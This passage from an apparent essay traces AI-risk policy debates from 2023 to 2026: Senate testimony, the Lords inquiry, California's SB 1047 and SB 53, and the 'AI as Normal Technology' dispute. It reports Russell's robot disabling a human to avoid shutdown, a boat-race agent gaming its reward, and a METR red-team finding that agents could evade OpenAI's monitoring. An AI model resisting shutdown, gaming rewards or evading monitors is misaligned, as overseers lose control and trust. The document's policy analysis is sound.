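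His alternative, which he described to the senators as "objective-driven AI", would plan its actions by using its world model to predict the outcome of each possible sequence. It would then pick the sequence that best achieved its objective without breaking any of its guardrails, which are limits that designers set. LeCun expected such systems to be "more controllable, more secure, more useful, smarter". He had a plausible reason, since the usual safety training makes a bad answer less likely, whereas a guardrail would exclude every plan that the system predicted would cross it.

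Russell agreed with much of this. He wrote that existing safety methods "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently", and he also wanted AI with a consistent world model and the ability to plan. But he doubted that people could write down the right objective.

### Can designers write the objective correctly?

Bengio and Russell testified earlier than LeCun, so they were not answering him in their testimony, but Russell and LeCun had already argued about this in a public Facebook exchange in 2019. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. The reward is 1, a person nearby has a 1 percent chance of switching the robot off before it finishes, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so it presses the button, which is instrumental convergence in its simplest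 form.

LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out safeguards. In Russell's example, any penalty greater than 0.01 for pressing the button would stop the robot from pressing it. But the penalty covers only that button, and the robot might still hide or lock the door. Russell told the Senate that more intelligent systems could preempt human interference and deceive people to achieve a badly specified objective.

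Bengio told the senators that designers cannot list every exception to an AI system's goal. He compared the goal to a contract, which cannot cover every circumstance, so a company can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. People tend to close loopholes only after someone has exploited them, but he thought that with a system more capable than people, society might have only a few chances to get the goal right.

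The comparison also gives LeCun some support, because companies routinely do business under incomplete contracts, and they can settle disputes in court and write a better contract next time. His position is reasonable if early failures are small and visible enough for engineers to learn from them, but it fails if a system can do irreversible damage or hide its failures before anyone corrects it. This danger was also central to Norbert Wiener's argument in 1960, and LeCun's design does not resolve it.

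Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, raised the problem at the hearing where LeCun testified. He described a program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to score points by crashing. In the original experiment, which OpenAI published in 2016, the boat circled a lagoon to keep hitting the same targets, repeatedly caught fire, and scored about 20 percent more than human players. The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, compared the example to HAL, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and asked whether the government should simply trust companies to test their own products. LeCun answered that regulation exists for products such as medical software, then described objective-driven AI without explaining how its designers would avoid the same problem.

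LeCun still does not expect language models to reach human-level intelligence, so he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a company that builds AI around world models. If language models do reach that level, he will have been wrong about how to achieve it, but his claim that objective-driven systems would be easier to control would still need to be tested separately.

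### Open models and the witnesses' interests

The sharpest policy dispute was over open models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. LeCun told the committee that AI assistants would one day handle all of people's dealings with the digital world, and that no single company should control them. He compared open models to the software that runs the internet, which became safer as more people examined it. He wanted governments to make sure that openness was not "regulated out of existence", but not to require it.

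Bengio, who described himself as a longtime advocate of open source, had asked the government in July to stop companies from releasing more large models as open source. Training such a model might cost $100 million, but someone who downloads it can cheaply adapt it to a harmful purpose, such as running fake accounts. Amodei thought the open models released so far posed limited risks, but he worried about models two or three years ahead. Ding preferred that companies offer models through their own servers, so that they can set rules for how people use them.

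LeCun said that Meta had vetted the people who could download the first Llama model, but he did not mention that someone had leaked it within about a week. In 2024, researchers linked to China's military published a paper on a chatbot they had built from an early Llama model. The paper supports Warner's concern that foreign militaries would use models released in the United States, but it does not show that they gained much from doing so.

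Each company's advice also suited its business. Meta gave its models away and stood to benefit if others built on them, while Anthropic sold access to its closed models. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at the July hearing, got Amodei to confirm that Google owned at least a tenth of Anthropic, and warned that a few companies might control the technology. On September 12, according to *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* from America's Newspapers, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the same subcommittee that its leaders' plan for regulating AI was a strong and positive step. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and large companies can afford licenses more easily than small ones. But Bengio and Russell, who had no comparable products to sell, also favored licensing.

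Russell's proposal would have been the hardest on the industry. If a system defamed a real person, he wanted the government to keep it off the market until its developer could show that this would never happen again. No language model developer could have met that standard in 2023, and models still sometimes invent facts about people. He accepted that consequence because he thought the threat of recall would push companies to understand what they build.

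### The House of Lords inquiry

In July 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by Baroness Stowell, began an inquiry into what Britain should do about large language models over the next one to three years. Unlike the Senate panels, the committee questioned AI companies, academics, publishers and officials in a single inquiry and then gave its conclusions in a written report, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, published on February 2, 2024.

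The witnesses disagreed about existential risk. Some thought that people could lose control of a sufficiently capable system. Others considered this risk speculative, and some feared that concern about it would lead to rules that favored the largest developers.

The committee thought the most immediate danger came from people using the models to make existing crimes, such as cyberattacks and fraud, easier and cheaper. It judged a catastrophe with thousands of deaths in Britain unlikely within three years, but did not rule it out. It thought an existential threat would almost certainly not appear within three years and was highly unlikely to appear within ten.

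The committee did not rule out that machines could eventually become so dangerous, and its judgment about the next ten years is less reassuring than it sounds. British government analysts usually reserve "highly likely" for probabilities of 80 to 90 percent. If the committee used the phrase that way, it left a 10 to 20 percent chance of an existential threat within a decade, which would justify far more than monitoring. It may have meant a much smaller chance, but it gave no figure.

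The committee concluded that the government's view of AI safety was too narrow and that it should pay more attention to economic opportunities and more immediate problems, including copyright. But it also called for mandatory safety tests of the riskiest models, and asked for the government's new AI Safety Institute to assess how a catastrophe could happen and what the warning signs would be. Like the Stanford panel in 2016, it warned officials against relying too heavily on AI companies for technical expertise.

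The Lords report appears to have had little effect on the government's view of catastrophic risk. Four days after the report came out, the government published its response to a separate consultation on AI regulation. It kept its policy of relying on existing regulators, gave them £10 million to build up their skills, and said that binding rules for the most capable models would eventually be needed, but not yet. In its formal reply to the committee that spring, it defended its balance between safety and opportunity.

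### What the testimony changed

According to Reuters, the July hearing alarmed senators from both parties, chiefly because of the biological attacks that Amodei had described. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, published a plan that included licenses for advanced AI and an independent oversight body, much as Bengio and Russell had recommended.

The witnesses may have strengthened a conclusion the senators had already reached. Blumenthal opened the July hearing by calling for a regulatory agency and said he was considering rules that included licenses and outside audits. He had read the witnesses' written statements by then, but he had also held two earlier hearings on AI. Congress did not enact the plan.

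LeCun's side had more success on open models. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study them, and in July 2024 the department advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the models for the time being, because the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. This reasoning was close to LeCun's claim that no serious harm had appeared. But Meta and many other companies and researchers had made the same case to the department directly, so the result cannot be credited to his testimony.

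A simpler explanation for the lack of a law is that Congress seldom regulates technology companies. Hawley complained in July that senators talked a great deal about the largest companies and passed nothing, and Warner made the same complaint about social media in September. Congress would probably have passed no law even if LeCun had never testified.

The choice of witnesses limited what senators could learn. Committee leaders decide whom to invite, and neither transcript explains their choices. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, praised the July panel in *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'* (Aguirre, 2023). Nobody on that panel doubted that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and LeCun's fellow witnesses were there to discuss war and China. Senators heard both views within weeks, but in separate hearings, so the scientists could not question each other's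 premises.

Senators also heard from skeptics at a series of private forums that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held in the fall of 2023. In a written statement that December, Andrew Ng called the fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" (Ng, 2023, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*).

The Judiciary subcommittee held another hearing on the subject on September 17, 2024. Its witnesses included William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the "stochastic parrots" paper (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). By then California's legislature had passed its own safety bill, SB 1047, and the governor had not yet decided whether to sign it.

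## California's frontier AI bill, SB 1047

Congress passed no law after these hearings, but in August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which was meant to prevent catastrophes from the most powerful AI models. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had introduced it that February. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He gave his reasons in writing, so they can be compared with what engineers had been telling him and the public.

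### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The smallest computing cluster the bill regulated, which could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, would need about 12 days at full speed to reach that number. The journalist Lovely wrote in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024) that no known model had yet used that many operations, so the bill was mainly about future systems.

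The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A court would look at what the model did, so it would not have to decide whether the model had a will, the question that had divided Arthur Samuel and Norbert Wiener.

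Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan that included tests. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the plan. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and it could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The bill would thus have required both the working switch and the timely information that Norbert Wiener had thought necessary for stopping a machine.

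If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and then $30 million, in addition to any damages. A developer that had taken reasonable care would not have broken the law just because a catastrophe happened.

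### "Hypothetical" harms

Opponents said that the harms were speculative, that the law should regulate uses rather than models, and that the bill would hurt open models and small developers. Only the first claim is deflationary, because it depends on what the technology can do.

Yann LeCun made that claim most bluntly. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed their letter. According to VentureBeat, LeCun replied that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, which he attributed to inexperience and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". He was making a forecast, as he had to the Senate, and did not need to claim that AI would always be harmless. The employees have turned out to be closer than LeCun on the pace of progress, though that does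 not show that the catastrophes they feared will follow.

Industry groups went further in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which called the harms theoretical and cited a study that found language models cannot learn independently and so pose no existential threat. But a model that only follows instructions can still help someone who gives it harmful instructions, and most of the bill was about that kind of misuse.

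The best evidence that deflationary research reached lawmakers is an August 19 letter from two California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo. Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and her district covers much of Silicon Valley. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly, copying Newsom, that Emily Bender's testimony to the committee in October 2023 had "directly contradicted many of the assumptions" behind the bill. They also wrote that rigorous statistics had debunked reports of "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models.

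The statistical study they cited, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, examined sudden jumps in ability as models grow. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90 percent per digit it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. A graph of correct answers shows a leap, although the model improved steadily. The study showed that many apparent leaps disappear when researchers give partial credit. This makes new abilities easier to predict, but it does not show that models lack them. The study also did not test the claim about "sparks", which came from a separate Microsoft paper on GPT-4.

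Bender had called for laws that make AI companies accountable for their products, so she may not have shared the conclusion that Lofgren and Eshoo used her work to support. The assembly passed the bill nine days after their letter, by 48 votes to 16.

Lofgren had also objected, in an August 7 letter to Senator Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats 2024), that the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, told KQED much the same. She would have preferred a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations.

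Senator Wiener answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the bill was about pathogens and attacks on the power grid, regardless of one's view of "Terminator" scenarios. He added that California usually deals with one problem per bill, and that about 30 other AI bills were still moving through the legislature. Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills in the month before the veto. In this case, at least, concern about catastrophe did not prevent the state from passing laws on present harms.

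### Regulating uses instead of models

Andrew Ng's main argument was that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than models. In *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad* (2024), a letter to his newsletter's readers, he compared a model to an electric motor, which people can put in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for bombs, he wrote, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. He credited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the principle that safety is a property of applications, not of models.

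This argument works well for most harms. The same model can write honest and fake product reviews, and the government can punish the fake ones directly. Ng noted in TIME that it had begun to do so. The argument works less well for weapons. Killing people with a virus is already a crime, and another law against it would hardly deter someone willing to commit mass murder. The developer can act earlier by testing whether its model gives such a person real help. Governments already restrict highly enriched uranium before anyone misuses it, although it has peaceful uses.

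The final bill also dealt with much of Ng's complaint. It required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that nobody would misuse their models. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms from other software to which the model had not materially contributed.

Ng argued that developers could not comply with the bill because people can easily strip the safety training from an open model and trick closed models into harmful answers. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the same facts would be a reason not to release it. His comparison of AI models to motors also fits agents poorly, since a motor does nothing until somebody builds a machine around it, while a company may sell a model that is ready to act.

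### Open models and small developers

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who helped start the boom in image recognition, raised mostly practical objections. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that programmers would be much more hesitant to build on an open model that someone could shut down, and that the shutdown requirement would "devastate the open-source community". LeCun was as alarmed, and wrote in a post that Lovely quotes, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die."

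Li was wrong about the switch, because the final text required developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, not copies that others had downloaded. The $100 million threshold also excluded nearly all start-ups. Lovely noted that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which led the opposition, had invested in Li's start-up, although that doesn't weaken her objections.

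Another part of the objection was sound, because developers were also responsible for the risks of copies that other people had modified, and a company cannot take back a model it has published. The safest legal course might have been to publish nothing, and small companies and universities depend on models that large companies give away. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, who supported the aim of making developers accountable, said in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) that public bodies and groups of researchers also train large models. Yoshua Bengio accepted that compliance would not be trivial for the most advanced open models, but he thought this was justified because nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release.

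### The case for the bill

On August 7, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill the "bare minimum". The bill required no license or permission from officials, and it relied on companies' own assessments of risk. It was much weaker than the licensing that Bengio and Stuart Russell had recommended to the U.S. Senate a year earlier. The fourth signatory, Lawrence Lessig, is a law professor and a founder of Creative Commons, which promotes the free sharing of creative work, so he was not an obvious opponent of openness.

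They thought some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades". They told investors who called the risks science fiction that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That reply is incomplete because a company would have to pay for audits and lawyers even if the danger did not exist. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, a Fortune article that Senator Wiener's office helped to place, Bengio (2024) added that the public should not let corporations "grade their own homework". Under the bill, companies would mostly have assessed themselves, though the annual audit would have been a check.

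Support from inside the industry is harder to explain by self-interest. According to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*, 113 people signed the employees' letter, and 37 of them worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Those 37 were a small, self-selected share of their companies' staff. Anthropic's chief executive had said in June that such regulation was premature, but after the August amendments the company concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

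The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024), which sponsored the bill, reported that 77 percent of voters supported it. Most voters probably didn't know its details, and the sponsors had an interest in wording the question favorably.

### What Newsom's veto message accepted

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Senator Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He disagreed with people who said there was "no problem here to solve" and rejected the argument that California should leave the subject to the federal government.

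Newsom accepted the argument that regulation should focus on how AI is used. He complained that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also thought it might curtail innovation. He did not mention open models, the shutdown requirement or liability, the subjects of the loudest complaints.

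His criticism of the size threshold ran against the deflationary view because it assumed that AI could cause real harm. He feared that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, and that the bill would give the public "a false sense of security". His concern about smaller models was reasonable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled the best public American ones in reasoning, although its training had used far less computing power than the bill's threshold.

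The criticism that the bill covered only large models was a poor reason for a veto, however. If small models are dangerous too, the remedy is to cover more models. Newsom wanted the state to evaluate "the system's actual risks", but the bill used size only to determine which developers had to run tests, and those tests measured the risks. The bill also required a state agency to update the computing threshold every year.

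The skeptics' influence is most visible in what Newsom wrote about evidence in his veto message. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and praised federal work "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". The same eight-word phrase appears in Lofgren's August 7 letter. The shared wording doesn't prove that he drew on her letter, since both may have taken it from a third document, but she had lobbied him directly. Demanding evidence is not itself deflationary, since it requires no opinion about what AI will be able to do, but in practice it favors skeptics when a harm would be too severe to let happen before acting.

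Newsom would probably have vetoed the bill even without any deflationary argument. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and so did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. He began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He then chose Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, to lead an expert group that would propose new rules (Fortune, 2024).

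### The laws that followed

The expert group published its final report in June 2025. It said that evidence of risks from weapons and from loss of control had grown even since its March draft. It recommended that developers disclose more, that outsiders check their claims, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

Senator Wiener turned some of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. SB 53 does not forbid the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it does not require a shutdown capability or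 an annual audit. It took effect in January 2026.

Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for regulating models by size, yet SB 53, which he signed, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. If Newsom had believed such scenarios were fantasy, he would have had an easy reason to veto the bill.

New York followed a similar path with its RAISE Act. In June 2025, legislators passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, The Paypers reported in November 2026 in *New York RAISE Act*. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks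 and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The audits start in 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have required them in California.

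The bills changed more than the argument over whether the harms were speculative. The revenue threshold addressed the complaint about small developers, and replacing the release ban with published plans removed most of the legal risk that had worried open-model developers. Anthropic, which had asked for extensive changes to SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. Neither California nor New York brought back the ban on releasing dangerous models, which lawmakers could have done if they had simply stopped believing that the harms were speculative.

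The evidence had also shifted, as the expert group said, and legislators could now act without settling the dispute. In 2025 the committee quoted the dilemma described in the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led, that early measures may prove unnecessary but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. A duty to publish plans and report incidents is a small burden if the skeptics are right, and if they are wrong it produces some of the evidence that Lofgren and Newsom had asked for, though the companies still decide most of what to test.

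## “AI as Normal Technology” and the reasoning-model dispute of 2025

In his letter against SB 1047, Andrew Ng credited two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, with the principle that safety is a property of applications rather than models. On April 15, 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published their much broader account of AI, *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They thought people could and should stay in control of AI, as they do of other tools, without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

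The essay became the best-known alternative to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a California research group, had released two weeks earlier. In that scenario, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), AI agents surpass people at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China begin an arms race.

### Why the effects might come slowly

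Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods, such as language models, from developing products that use them and from adopting those products. Adoption takes time because organizations, such as hospitals, have to change how they work before a product helps them much. A laboratory can produce a better model in months without making these organizations change any sooner.

The main example in "AI as Normal Technology" is the electric factory. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from the new power source until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

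The harm that errors can cause also slows development. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could test them in harder conditions only after the cars had proved safe in easier ones. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra added that people may refuse to be test subjects while a system learns from its failures.

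Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of people taking the bar exam, but the exam rewards memorized knowledge, and much of a lawyer's work has no single correct answer to grade. They therefore defend researchers who replace a test once a machine passes it, which critics call moving the goalposts. They compare these researchers to climbers who reach an apparent summit and see a higher peak behind it.

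"AI as Normal Technology" cites a study which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the productivity gain by the share of hours gives an implied gain of 25 percent in the hours when people used AI. The total gain was small because people used AI little, and it could grow quickly if they used it more.

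### Control as an engineering problem

Narayanan and Kapoor think "superintelligence" as people usually conceive it is incoherent, and that the word "intelligence" obscures the importance of power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI will probably become more capable indefinitely, but a catastrophe would require capable systems to gain great power and then escape human control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep such systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, making a system's aims match what people want, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep systems from gaining it.

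"AI as Normal Technology" proposes controlling AI with methods that engineers already use, including audits, monitoring and circuit breakers, which stop a process when something goes wrong. It also answers Norbert Wiener's worry that machines act too fast for people to correct them, using the example of nuclear reactors, where narrow automated tools handle the parts that need superhuman speed and people keep control of the whole. This approach works where engineers can isolate the fast part in advance, but it works less well in war or finance, where an opponent may gain by automating more.

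Narayanan and Kapoor compare making a model that nobody can abuse to "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things". Shin (2025) quotes the line in *AI as Normal Technology*, an account of a discussion among machine-learning practitioners in Austin. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell from the request whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. An email provider can check the sender and the links, so it is better placed to block the fraud.

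For catastrophic risks, "AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities in a few hands, as governments do with nuclear weapons. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argued that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden. A country that has relied on keeping a model secret has few defenses if the model leaks.

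Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns institutions rather than the inside of a network, so it does not depend on the claim that AI is "just statistics". They could hold the same view of a machine that understood everything it wrote. Experiments such as the Othello study, which undermined the parrot argument, therefore do not weaken theirs. Sudden economic upheaval or a serious loss of control would count against it.

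"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It argues that chance limits any forecaster and that the best human teams are already close to the limit. The practitioners in Austin thought the essay did not adequately explain the forecasting claim. They doubted the persuasion claim because chatbots seemed to have had a dangerous influence on some vulnerable teenagers. They also objected that the essay largely left out military AI, where secrecy and competition weaken the controls it relies on.

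Someone who hears only the title can easily take it as reassurance. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, predicted that the phrase would become a misinterpreted catchphrase. Critics of the industry disliked it for a different reason. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) pointed out that calling AI normal is a very different claim from the one in the pair's 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*.

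### The critics and the authors' replies

The fullest rebuttal is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It first argues that the boldest users of AI will determine how fast it spreads, so the caution of hospitals and courts matters little. Its example is Grok, the chatbot made by the company behind the social network X. In July 2025 the company released an untested update, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse. The company briefly withdrew Grok, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The example shows that some companies are reckless, but a chatbot's posts are not the kind of high-stakes decision for which Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted slow adoption.

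The argument is stronger for the AI laboratories, which know how to use their own models and face few regulatory barriers. This leads to the AI Futures Project's main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. It expects that within two to ten years models will speed up the research that produces better models, a process called recursive self-improvement. Capabilities could then rise steeply before most businesses had adopted even the earlier systems, and the new systems could help overcome the remaining obstacles.

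The AI Futures Project also denies that the long development of driverless cars reveals a natural speed limit, since some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. The comparison leaves out the 16 years teenagers have already spent learning how objects and people move, but it shows that learning to drive need not take decades of driving data.

The AI Futures Project answers the charge that superintelligence is incoherent by citing a satirical 2017 paper that used the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since nobody can say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet is still bigger than both.

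The two sides also disagreed about how widely doctors already used AI. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two surveys almost certainly measured different things.

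The second set of figures comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025. There they also explained why their original essay hardly mentions self-improvement. They argued that the main obstacles to deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if recursive self-improvement were achieved, though they thought the field was nowhere close to that.

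They were more confident about safety. Controlling AI without solving alignment, they wrote, "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Later evidence is mixed. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a three-week test of how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When the test began, OpenAI was also not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. It has since started to, which supports the view that control is a matter of known engineering, although a leading laboratory had not done that engineering until outsiders tested its systems.

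The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the essay's account of jobs but not of risk. He argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because its makers do not know in advance what it will be able to do, and that this justifies extraordinary restrictions. In a 2026 reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to change. They argued that the danger depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. As a precedent, they cited software that searches other programs for security flaws. It has outperformed people for years and anyone can download it, but defenders have gained from it because they know their own systems better.

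They also tried to define an extraordinary restriction as one that applies before a harm has occurred, limits people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. SB 1047 would have met the first two conditions but not the third, since a legislature passed it. Kapoor and Narayanan think such measures gain only a few months, because freely downloadable models soon catch up with the best closed ones.

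Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also opposes nonproliferation, but in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* she complains that many opponents stop at opposing it, although the danger remains. She proposes building defenses during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the interval before a capability becomes cheap.

In November 2025 the rival camps published a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025). According to an abstract, they agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They also favored independent audits and wanted governments to prevent unmonitored self-improvement. Both camps could therefore have supported a law like California's SB 53, whatever they thought of SB 1047.

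### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, made a narrower claim about reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers tested these models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time, and compared two reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better while writing less, and on medium ones the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

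One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. A player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a spare peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk, then the N − 1 disks on top of it again. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has

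2ᴺ − 1 moves

The researchers asked the models to write out every move. Suppose a move takes about 10 tokens to write and a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

A model with the same small error rate on every move would appear to collapse as the tower grew. Yann LeCun uses the same calculation to argue that language models drift into error.

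Alex Lawsen soon published *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and acknowledged that the language model Claude Opus had written most of it. It argued that the tests had mistaken limits on output length for failures of reasoning. A 15-disk answer would have been several times longer than the models could produce, and they sometimes wrote that they were stopping to save space. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models solved the 15-disk puzzle. The comment also noted that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles, in which a small boat must carry pairs of people across under certain rules, had no solution, but Apple had counted the models' failures to solve them as errors.

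Lawsen added that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. A simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas a river crossing may need only a dozen trips but requires the player to search for them.

Output limits do not explain all of the failures, though. An answer for 10 disks would have fit, yet one of the reasoning models Apple tested typically made its first mistake after about 100 of the 1,023 moves. Giving the models the correct method did not help much. Apple therefore found that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure by hand, which is a real weakness and an example of the gap between capability and reliability that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. This does not by itself show that the models cannot reason, since most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

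The critic Gary Marcus welcomed Apple's paper as support for his long-standing doubts about language models. The paper gave little reason to worry less about advanced AI, because a system that can write and run a program to solve a puzzle does not need to list the moves itself. Its suggestion that reasoning models face fundamental limits has also looked weaker since models began proving famous conjectures in 2026.

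### GPT-5 and "the Doomer narratives"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after long speculation that it would be a step toward artificial general intelligence. In *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, Read called it "a pretty normal upgrade" and quoted a Reddit user who now felt much less concerned about superintelligence.

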